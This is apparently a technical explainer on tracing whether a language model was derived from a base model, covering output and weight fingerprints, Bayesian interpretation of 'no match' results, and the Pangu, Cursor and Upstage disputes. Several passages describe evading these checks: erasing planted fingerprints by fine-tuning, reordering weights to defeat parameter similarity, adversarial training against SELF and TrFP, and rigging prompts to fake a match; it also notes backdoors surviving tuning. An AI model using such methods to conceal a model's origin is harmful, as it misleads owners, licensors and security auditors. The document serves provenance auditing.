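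The two papers also used different suspects and defined "related" differently. Zhang and colleagues included pairs of models descended from the same base, and deliberately chose three separate Qwen families that are hard to tell apart. Neither paper's detection rate should be used to correct the other's.

Prompt format could still account for some of the original 25 misses. Hu and colleagues don't specify whether they used chat templates for the fingerprints or the benchmarks. If the chosen format suited most suspects but not a few, it could have caused both the lower benchmark scores and the failed matches in those few, even if they had lost little knowledge.

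### Losing a fingerprint without losing accuracy

Some fingerprints disappear while general scores stay level. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested a *planted* fingerprint, a secret prompt and reply that the owner trains into a model before release. They then fine-tuned three fingerprinted models on program code for 15,000 steps:

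| Base | Planted reply before fine-tuning | Planted reply after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral | 100% | 25% |

Yang and colleagues report that the fine-tuning did not affect the models' usefulness, which they measured on HellaSwag and MMLU. The same code training left a different planted fingerprint almost intact on Llama, with a 98% response rate. That fingerprint relied on the internal representation of a made-up word, and the training didn't change this representation because the word never appeared in the code data.

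A planted reply is a single memorised habit and may be easier to erase than the hundreds of natural preferences LLMPrint uses, so these figures don't apply to it. But they do show that a fingerprint can disappear even when benchmark scores don't fall.

### The closest existing evidence for the claim

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. Its test relies on language models remembering text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. An owner who kept the training order can check whether a suspect gives higher probabilities to later examples. If the owner shuffled the data, an independent model would show that pattern only by chance, so the test yields an exact p-value.

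Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose training order is public. All but four gave p-values of at most one in a hundred million. The three models with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Their average loss per token, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their bases. The typical probability of the correct token had therefore fallen from about 5% to between 0.4% and 1.1%. The researchers conclude that these models escaped detection only by losing much of their quality.

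More training alone didn't hide a model's origin. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint was still easy to trace (p-value about $10^{-66}$) after its developers doubled its training from 70,000 to 140,000 steps. Those extra steps were ordinary pretraining, which doesn't degrade a model the way narrow fine-tuning can.

This is the best support for the view that damage causes misses, but it has limits. The test uses the probabilities a model assigns to pretraining text, so a model that has become much worse at predicting such text has lost the signal the test depends on. A chat model can also become worse at predicting web text while keeping its MMLU score.

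Size also mattered. All four exceptions had 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size in the trial. One of them, tuned on a set of instructions called Tulu, had a p-value of 0.33, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model tuned on Tulu data had a p-value of about $10^{-27}$.

Some apparent misses may come from wrong labels rather than damage. The test strongly indicated that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states. If an uploader on Hugging Face names the wrong base, a correct "no match" counts as a miss.

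### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have plotted detection rates against benchmark drops for a full set of derived models. The 463 suspects of Hu and colleagues would be a good place to start:

1. Confirm each suspect's base, from its weights where possible.
2. Run the three benchmarks on every suspect and base, with the same scoring rule and a prompt format that works for both.
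3. Run the provenance test on every suspect in one fixed format, and record the match rate as well as the verdict.
4. Group the suspects by benchmark drop and compare detection rates between the groups, separately for each base.
5. Repeat the provenance test with the other prompt format.

If detection falls steadily in both formats as the benchmark drop grows, Hu and colleagues are right about the pattern. If the link disappears once the format is fixed, prompting caused most of the earlier misses. If detection hardly varies with the drop, the test needs improvement.

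The match rate matters because the verdicts discard most of the information. With 438 suspects detected and 25 missed, some groups would contain no misses, but their average match rates could still differ clearly. A group of 40 suspects with a detection rate of 80% would have a 95% interval for that rate of about 12 points either way.

Even a much smaller study would help. Hu and colleagues could benchmark 50 of the detected suspects, chosen at random. If none had lost more than eight points, then probably at most about 6% of all detected suspects have lost that much, and the missed models would be unusually damaged by comparison.

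Even the full study would not separate a loss of accuracy from a change in behaviour. To do that, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with different methods, such as supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, until each had the same benchmark drop, and then measure how far each copy's outputs had moved from the base's. If detection followed the change in outputs more closely than the benchmark drop, the drop would be only a rough proxy for what makes a model hard to trace.

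Company A can check this on a small scale now. If it has benchmarked a dozen or two public derivatives of its own base to judge B's drop, it can run the provenance test on them too. Twenty models are too few to draw a curve, but if four of them have lost ten points or more and the test still detects all four, A has less reason to blame degradation for its "no match" on B's model.

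## Testing origin from weights and internal activity

Startup B's training may have changed its model's outputs more than its weights. If company A can get those weights, it can look for traces of its base model in them, even after a comparison of outputs has found no match. Getting the weights is easy if B has published the model, but otherwise A may have to go to court. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who first compares outputs and then, with enough grounds for suspicion, requests the weights through legal channels. If the output comparison missed a real match, A would have a weaker case for seeing the weights.

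With the weights, A can compare them directly, compare quantities that stay the same when somebody rearranges the weights, or run both models and compare their internal activity.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test pairs each weight in the base with the weight in the same position in the suspect. It treats each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

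$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a base model has just three weights, 3, 1 and −2, and further training changes them to 3.1, 0.9 and −1.9. The similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.999. Two models trained separately usually score close to zero, because their weights agree in sign about as often as they disagree. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 588 pairs of unrelated models this way and found an average similarity of 0.034, with no pair reaching 0.5.

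The test works only if the weights keep their positions. If B reorders the three weights as 1, −2 and 3, and reorders the connected weights to match, the similarity falls to −0.36 while the outputs stay the same. When Tang and colleagues reordered every part of Llama-3.1-8B that allows it, the parameter similarity to the original fell to 0.04. B could hide a model from this test in minutes, without training. The test also fails when B removes parts of the network (*pruning*), since the remaining weights no longer match the original's positions.

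### Quantities that survive rearranging

An *attention* layer computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ affect this computation only through their product, $W_QW_K^{\top}$. If a query weight is 6 and the matching key weight is 2, their product is 12, and it stays 12 if B doubles one weight and halves the other.

B can still reorder the product's rows and columns, so these tests reduce it further to its *singular values*, which measure how far a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Both of these matrices have singular values of 3 and 1:

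$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right is the one on the left with its rows swapped. Compared entry by entry, their cosine similarity is 0.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the 256 largest singular values of this product in each of a model's first eight layers. It adds 256 eigenvalues, another set of scaling factors that survives such changes, from the related product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their lists, and a distance below 24 counts as a match. GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses singular values from every layer and includes the attention layer's other two matrices, value and output. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first works out which layers correspond.

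Singular values also resist training to some extent. A standard result, Weyl's inequality, limits how far any of them can move when training adds a change $\Delta M$ to a matrix $M$:

$$|\sigma_i(M+\Delta M)-\sigma_i(M)|\le\|\Delta M\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the largest singular value of the change, so a small change to the matrix can't change any singular value by much. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly affects the directions with small singular values, so their fingerprint uses the large singular values.

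### Patterns of internal activity

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, instead run the models on 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and record how the model's attention shifts. For example, if an attention unit, on reaching "intersect", puts 40% of its attention on "never" in the first prompt and 25% on "always" in the second, the shift is −15 percentage points. AttnDiff condenses each unit's shifts into three singular values.

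Two models may have different numbers of layers and units, so the test doesn't match these values one to one. It makes a 60-by-60 table for each model, showing how similar its reactions to any two prompt pairs are. It then compares the tables by *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KK')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(K'K')}}$$

Here $K$ and $K'$ are the two tables after subtracting their averages, and the numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Identical tables score 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole test takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

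TrFP, the method of Tang and colleagues, follows the list of numbers that represents the last token of a prompt, called its hidden state, as each layer updates it. For layer $l$ the test records the size of the update relative to the state $h_l$:

$$\rho_l=\frac{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

The ratio $\rho_l$ is 0.2 if the state has length 10 and the layer moves it by 2. For 200 prompts, the fingerprint also includes how much this ratio changes from one layer to the next and how far the state has travelled from its starting point. Reordering the weights doesn't change any of these lengths.

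### The heavily retrained descendants of Llama 2

Several papers tested their methods on the same six published descendants of Llama-2-7B, which received between 5 million and 700 billion tokens of further training. The similarities below come from *AttnDiff* and the distances from *SELF*. Logits are the raw scores a model converts into token probabilities, so logit similarity compares models' outputs.

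| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Parameter similarity | Logit similarity | AttnDiff similarity | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 1.21 |
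| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.78 | 0.989 | 12.66 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.64 | 0.986 | 12.71 |

The outputs of the last three models have clearly drifted. A logit similarity of 0.64 or even 0.84 would not help trace them, because unrelated models can score higher. Wang and colleagues measured a logit similarity of 0.84 for Llemma and 0.997 for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. Their own singular-value test gave Llemma 0.95 and Qwen 0.00. TrFP scored above 0.999 for all six descendants.

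Even the parameter similarity of 0.505, after 700 billion tokens of further training, is stronger evidence than it looks, since unrelated pairs average 0.034. But the figure depends on how the program lines up the weights. *SELF* quotes parameter similarities from an earlier paper for the same models, and those for Code Llama (0.0105) and Llemma (0.0098) are as low as those of unrelated models. WizardMath scores 0.025 there and 0.997 in the table. A difference in vocabulary size could cause such a drop, because it shifts the positions of later weights in a flattened list.

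More training doesn't always move a model further from its base. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has a lower logit similarity to Llama 2 than Code Llama does, despite a fortieth of the training, perhaps because learning a new language changes the outputs more than learning to program does. Llemma's developers trained Code Llama for another 200 billion tokens on mathematics, but Llemma's SELF distance from Llama 2 is only 0.04 greater than Code Llama's.

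A measure that doesn't change when a model's weights are reordered can still change greatly with training. ICS, an older test that also compares products of weight matrices, scored exactly 1 on the reordered copies of Llama-3.1-8B, but Tang and colleagues found that it fell to 0.016 for Llemma. The score may have been that low because they ran the test on the last two layers. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng applied their own method to the first eight layers, it clearly separated derived models from unrelated ones. When they used the last eight, some unrelated models came out closer to the base model than some derived ones.

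### Setting the benchmark drop beside the distance

None of these papers reports MMLU, HellaSwag or PIQA scores for Code Llama or Llemma, so the Llama 2 descendants can't show how the benchmark drop relates to the traces in the weights. But *SELF* also gives distances for four models that Harmon and colleagues benchmarked against their bases:

| Derived model | Base | Average change on general tests, in points | SELF distance |
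|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | between +0.6 and +2.8 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | +6.1 | 4.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −6.6 | 13.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −1.4 | 20.98 |

The Coder model lost few benchmark points, but Harmon and colleagues had already found a large change in its weights. Here too it is the furthest from its base, close to the threshold of 24. The Math model lost nearly five times as many points but is much easier to trace. In this small sample, the benchmark drop doesn't predict how hard a model is to trace from its weights.

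The amount of training probably matters more. Both Qwen models with large distances had extensive further pretraining, while the Instruct model had only lighter post-training.

### Ruined outputs and recognisable weights

Zhang, Xu and Zheng also trained Llama-2-7B to escape their test. In one version, they pushed its fingerprint away from the original model's. By the ninth training step, the model's predictions had become unacceptably poor, but the distance between the two fingerprints was still below 17.

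In another version, they pushed the fingerprint towards that of Qwen2.5-7B. After 15 steps, the model's *perplexity* on a standard set of news text was 4,071, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.02%. The Pythia models that escaped the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues gave the correct token 0.4% to 1.1%, though on different text. The ruined Llama model was still much closer to its original (a distance of 6.1) than to Qwen (52.7).

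A model can therefore lose nearly all its abilities and keep its fingerprint, at least when the damage is quick. Fifteen steps can ruin a network's outputs without moving most of its weights far. This kind of damage is more like careless training at too high a learning rate than like Code Llama's training on 500 billion tokens. If B's fifteen-point drop came from a short, badly run fine-tune, A has a good chance of finding the base in the weights. If it came from a long retraining, the Llama 2 and Qwen results are the better guide, and they are still encouraging, though the margin is smaller.

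Pruning also moves the distance closer to the threshold. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters had a distance of 23.3, just inside the threshold, and further training brought it back down to 16.8.

### Unrelated models that look alike

Tests of internal activity have not reliably kept false positives low. *AttnDiff* reports similarities below 0.22 for several unrelated models, but its precision and recall figures imply that a threshold of 0.25 caught all 36 derived models and wrongly flagged 8 of 33 unrelated ones.

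Tang and colleagues found a bigger problem, which is that unrelated models also score high on AttnDiff. They tested it on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and only 28.6% of them scored below 0.5, the threshold they took from earlier tests. Related pairs averaged 0.988, so a higher threshold would have worked better. Even so, Llemma's 0.986 is much weaker evidence of shared origin if an unrelated model typically scores 0.75 than if it scores 0.2.

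CKA is part of the cause. It gives high similarity scores even to random noise when there are far more measurements per prompt than prompts. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values, and got a score of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

The correction didn't solve the problem for real models. The hidden states of seven separately trained models still had pairwise similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the trained weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to make the models more alike. They suggest that models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. The pretrained Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B than to its own Instruct version.

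TrFP did better on the same 56 models. Its scores averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. Direct parameter comparison also classified every unrelated pair correctly but missed 8.3% of the related ones. SELF was tested on a different collection of 65 models descended from seven bases, where it found 97.9% of derived models at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on that collection, so A should expect slightly worse results on new models.

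Tests that use prompts can also let an accuser cheat. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for input tokens that would make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look like Llama-2-7B under an older test. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95% without any change to either model. A could reassure B by fixing its prompts before seeing the suspect, or by using a test that needs no prompts. But A shouldn't publish the prompts beforehand. When Tang and colleagues trained models to evade TrFP on a known set of prompts, the similarity fell towards −1 on those prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private set.

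### Qwen's traces in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

Most of these tests check whether two particular models match. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested more loosely for the family a model came from. They checked whether origins were still detectable in NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own pretrained models.

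Cisco's tool compares weights. For each Nemotron model, it found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL's tool compares outputs and uses the 100 nearest models out of 1,159.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
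| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

A Nemotron model with Qwen ancestry had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours by weights, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. This isn't a detection rate, because neighbours were counted by publisher. NVIDIA published all 22 such Nemotron models in the catalogue, so if one model's 15 nearest neighbours all came from the other 21, its Qwen share would be zero despite their shared Qwen ancestry.

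The groups also overlap. When measured by weights, the Qwen share of individual models ranged from 7% to 33% both for those with Qwen ancestry and for NVIDIA's own. A model with a 20% share could belong to either group, so A couldn't use this method to decide B's case.

Chang and colleagues don't accept statistical similarity between weights as proof of descent on its own. They require official documentation, verification of checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis. Shared architecture, training data or teacher models can also produce similarity. NVIDIA's own models, for example, had a Qwen share at the chance level when measured from weights but above it when measured from outputs, possibly because NVIDIA uses Qwen models to generate some of its training data. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as the different catalogues.

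### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter *mixture of experts*, which is a model that activates only a small part of its network for each token (Huawei, *Pangu Pro MoE*, 2025). Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it several times and training further, which is called *upcycling*.

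*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reduces each attention matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights. It tracks this number from the first layer to the last, then correlates the resulting curves of two models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

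Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that it had not based the model on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that the model was the first large one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

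The accusers also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code (Zhang, 2025, TMTPost). Huawei said the model referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, Yicai Global reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused program code, which is separate from reusing weights.

The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared origin than it seems. The test measures little about a matrix beyond how widely its weights spread, and two separately trained models can share a trend such as a wider spread in later layers. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation, expected even among models that share training methods and infrastructure. If two such models can reach 0.9 without one descending from the other, 0.927 is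 only slightly above that range. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated pairs score that high.

GhostSpec, which keeps far more detail from each matrix, supports the suspicion. Wang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.93 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.95 between Pangu and an NVIDIA maths model derived from Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B and a coding model derived from it scored only 0.87. But Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which came from different companies, scored 0.78, so the test can produce high scores for models with no known relationship. Wang and colleagues describe the connection between Pangu and Qwen as potential and say it needs further evidence.

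Both tests use the same attention weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated kinds of evidence would be. Checkpoints from the start of Pangu's training would test more directly whether it came from Qwen. If Huawei began from random weights, the earliest checkpoints should look nothing like Qwen.

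## Deciding what a "no match" result is worth

Company A can't be certain whether startup B's model comes from A's base model by comparing the models' outputs or weights. After a "no match" result, A can still estimate the probability that it does, using the test's true and false positive rates and how likely derivation seemed before the test.

### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose A has 200 suspects, 100 of which come from its base. The test flags 95 of those and none of the unrelated models. It returns "no match" for the other 5 and for all 100 unrelated models, so a suspect with that result has a 5 in 105 chance, or about 5%, of coming from A's base.

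Now suppose that all 200 suspects have lost a lot of general accuracy, and that the test then catches only half of the derived models. The "no match" group contains 50 derived models and 100 unrelated ones, so a suspect in that group has a 33% chance of being derived. The 50% detection rate is an assumption.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

$$P(\text{derived}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{p\,(1-t)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

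Here $p$ is the probability of derivation before the test, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran Model Provenance Testing on 160 models derived from 16 bases. The test correctly matched 146 of them to their bases and made one false match in 2,400 comparisons with wrong bases. If $p = 0.5$, a "no match" from that test leaves about an 8% chance that the suspect was derived from the base.

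A test that has never made a false match may still have a false positive rate above zero. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) handles this with an upper confidence bound. After 100 unrelated trials without a false match, the 95% bound is $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3%. Using 3% in the formula raises the result in the first example only from 4.8% to 4.9%.

The true positive rate matters much more, and the average may not apply to a given suspect. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), a weight-comparison kit found 94.6% of derived models. It caught every standard fine-tune and quantised model, and all its errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. If A applied the average to every suspect, A would trust a "no match" result too little for a lightly tuned model and too much for a rebuilt one.

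### Where the starting odds come from

The starting probability should reflect all the evidence apart from the test. A leaked model identifier like the one in Cursor's editor would raise it, and a full set of training logs would lower it. The table gives the chance of derivation that remains after a "no match", assuming no false positives:

| Chance before the test | Test catches 95% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
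|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

If A had good reason to be 90% sure that the suspect came from a particular base model, a "no match" from a test that catches half of the models derived from that base should leave A 82% sure.

A and B can agree on how much a "no match" should change the odds of derivation, even though they will rarely agree on the starting odds. If the test has no false positives, a "no match" divides those odds by 20 when the test catches 95% of comparable models, but by only 2 when it catches half. A can report this factor and let a judge or licensing officer apply it to their own starting odds.

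A match is also less likely to be correct when the starting odds are low. Suppose A scans 1,000 public models, 10 of which come from A's base model, with a test that catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test will find 9 or 10 real descendants and wrongly flag about 10 unrelated models, so each match has about a 50% chance of being correct.

### How the benchmark drop changes the calculation

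A large drop weakens a "no match" far more than it weakens a match. With even starting odds and a false positive rate of 1%, the chances of derivation are:

| Result | Test catches 95% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 4.8% | 33.6% |
| Match | 99.0% | 98.0% |

A "no match" is convincing only if derived models rarely produce one, and heavy damage may make them produce it more often. Missing more derived models doesn't weaken a match, which is convincing because unrelated models rarely produce one. Damage would weaken a match only if it caused false matches, as it could under LLMPrint's rule for ties.

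A weaker model trained from scratch would also score lower, so the drop alone is not evidence that B copied A's model. A very large drop may count slightly against copying, because drops of fifteen points are rare among published derived models, while unrelated models of similar size can easily differ by that much.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of derived models and 9% of unrelated ones score at least fifteen points below A's base. Seeing such a drop would move even odds to 3 to 1 against derivation. A "no match" from a test that catches half of degraded models would then move them to 6 to 1 against, a 14% chance that the model is derived. The 33% in the earlier example is right only if A still thought the odds were even after seeing the drop.

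### Three suspects

Suppose A investigates a legal assistant, a maths tutor and a coding model. After seeing the benchmark scores, it thinks each has an even chance of having come from its base. A has also run its provenance test on public derivatives of that base and on 60 unrelated models, and none of the unrelated models matched.

**The legal assistant** scores 2 points below the base on MMLU, and the test finds no match. The test detected 19 of 20 public derivatives with similarly small drops, which puts the chance of derivation at about 5%. Because 20 models is a small sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 75%, and the chance of derivation as high as 20%. A concludes that the assistant is probably not derived from the base, and can close the case unless other evidence turns up.

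The maths tutor scores 20 points below the base, and the test finds no match. Only six public derivatives have lost fifteen points or more, and the test detected three of them. That detection rate implies a 33% chance that the tutor was derived from the base. With only six models, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, and the chance of derivation anywhere from 11% to 47%, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

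A can narrow that range by making its own comparison models. It could train copies of its base on maths, with different data and settings, until each has lost about 20 points, and then count how many the test identifies as derived. If it identifies 28 of 30, the "no match" is good evidence that the tutor isn't derived from A's base. If it identifies only 5 of 30, A should stop using this test on the tutor and ask for the weights.

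**The coding model** also scores 20 points below the base, but the test finds a match. The test produced no false matches on 60 unrelated models, but its false positive rate could still be about 5%. Even at that rate, and with a test that detects only half of degraded models, the chance that the coding model was derived from the base is 91%, so the verdict is "probably derived". Before acting on it, A should check that the unrelated models included rival coding models and that tied or unreadable answers didn't produce the match.

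A match also doesn't show which model came first. Li and colleagues determine this by comparing the two models' weights with those of a third model from the same family. Training usually moves two children of the same parent model in nearly unrelated directions. But measured from one child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are similar, because both include reversing the first child's training. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions.

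### Whether it matters if a damaged copy escapes

Some would say that A needn't worry about the maths tutor, because people copy a model to get its abilities cheaply, and a copy too damaged for the test to match has presumably lost much of what made it worth copying. It would therefore win few customers from A. Zhang and colleagues make a milder version of this point, saying that practical testing will probably focus on capable models.

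This argument is reasonable if A cares only about lost sales and the suspect is bad at everything. But general benchmarks don't measure a specialised model's value in its own field. OpenMath2 got better at written maths problems despite its large overall drop, so a maths tutor built the same way could be a good product. Cursor's Composer 2 is a commercial example. In The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, a co-founder says it "won't help you do your taxes", which won't matter to customers who want a coding model.

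Dataconomy reports that a Cursor vice-president, while confirming that Composer 2 came from Kimi, said the company's own training was "why evals are very different" from those of Kimi K2.5. Different scores therefore don't prove that a model is independent of a suspected base.

Licence terms also apply however much post-training has lowered a model's benchmark scores. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, Kimi K2.5's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently in commercial products.

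An auditor looking for inherited security flaws has even less reason to ignore a copy whose benchmark scores have fallen, because post-training can lower those scores without removing the flaws. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, survived supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Not every flaw survives, so the auditor still has to test the suspect for the flaw itself.

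A can check how far the argument applies by testing the tutor on maths, the work it was built for. If the tutor beats the base model, a missed detection could harm the owner. If it is worse at maths too, the owner loses little by missing it, though a security auditor should still want to know whether the tutor came from that base.

### What counts as proof

A probability of 91% may justify an investigation, but it isn't enough to establish derivation under the standard that Chang and colleagues applied to the Nemotron models. That standard, from Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, calls for official documentation, checkpoint verification or authoritative outside analysis. The documentation has to name the parent model and the method of derivation, and the analysis has to be peer-reviewed or widely cited. Verifying checkpoints can mean comparing them layer by layer or rerunning the derivation.

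Similar architecture, naming or benchmark performance isn't enough to establish a model's provenance. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against attributing a model or enforcing a licence based on a Stemma score alone. They want testers to read the score alongside documentation, licences and development records.

In the Upstage dispute, the accuser's main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals inside the network. Upstage's chief executive replied that these weights would look alike in any pair of large language models. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the accuser apologised the day after Upstage showed its training logs, and that he said he had gone public before doing further checks. If he had first compared a few unrelated models, he would have known whether 96.8% was unusual.

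When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the two models independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, while later reviews and licensing audits can catch a missed derivation. That default makes sense for a public catalogue, where every pair needs a label. In A's report, however, it would give the legal assistant and the maths tutor the same label, although the chance of derivation is about 5% for one and 33% for the other. It could also discourage the later reviews it relies on, since few people audit a model already labelled "independent".

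A should therefore allow itself to report "inconclusive". *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), which tests where training data came from, offers a precedent. Its audit makes a positive finding only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.5. For one unrelated dataset the interval ran from 0.46 to 0.53, and the audit reported insufficient evidence.

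### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat A's tests and recalculate the probability from different starting odds. For the maths tutor, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "derived" | Made from the base's weights |
| Benchmark settings | Same program and same five examples for both models; options scored by probability; results with and without the chat template |
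| Benchmark drop | 20 points on MMLU (95% interval 19.2 to 20.8); 25% of answers went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right |
| Provenance test | 3,000 plain-text prompts; 29% agreement with the base and 30% with the closest control |
| Detection rate at comparable drift | 3 of 6 public derivatives that had lost at least fifteen points |
| False matches | 0 of 60 unrelated models |
| Chance of derivation | 33% from even odds, with a range of 11% to 47% |
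| Verdict | Inconclusive |

The meaning of "derived" needs an entry because definitions differ. Cisco also counts a model as derived if it was distilled, meaning it learned to imitate a teacher model, even if it started from fresh weights. The same model could be independent under A's definition.

The report should state the prompt format, because a mismatch in format can hide a real match. The detection rate should come from models that resemble the suspect in both their training and their drop in benchmark scores, since two models can lose the same number of points even if one's outputs have moved much further from the base model's. These tests are mostly designed for cases where nobody is trying to evade them, so the detection rate may be lower when a developer is deliberately hiding a copy.
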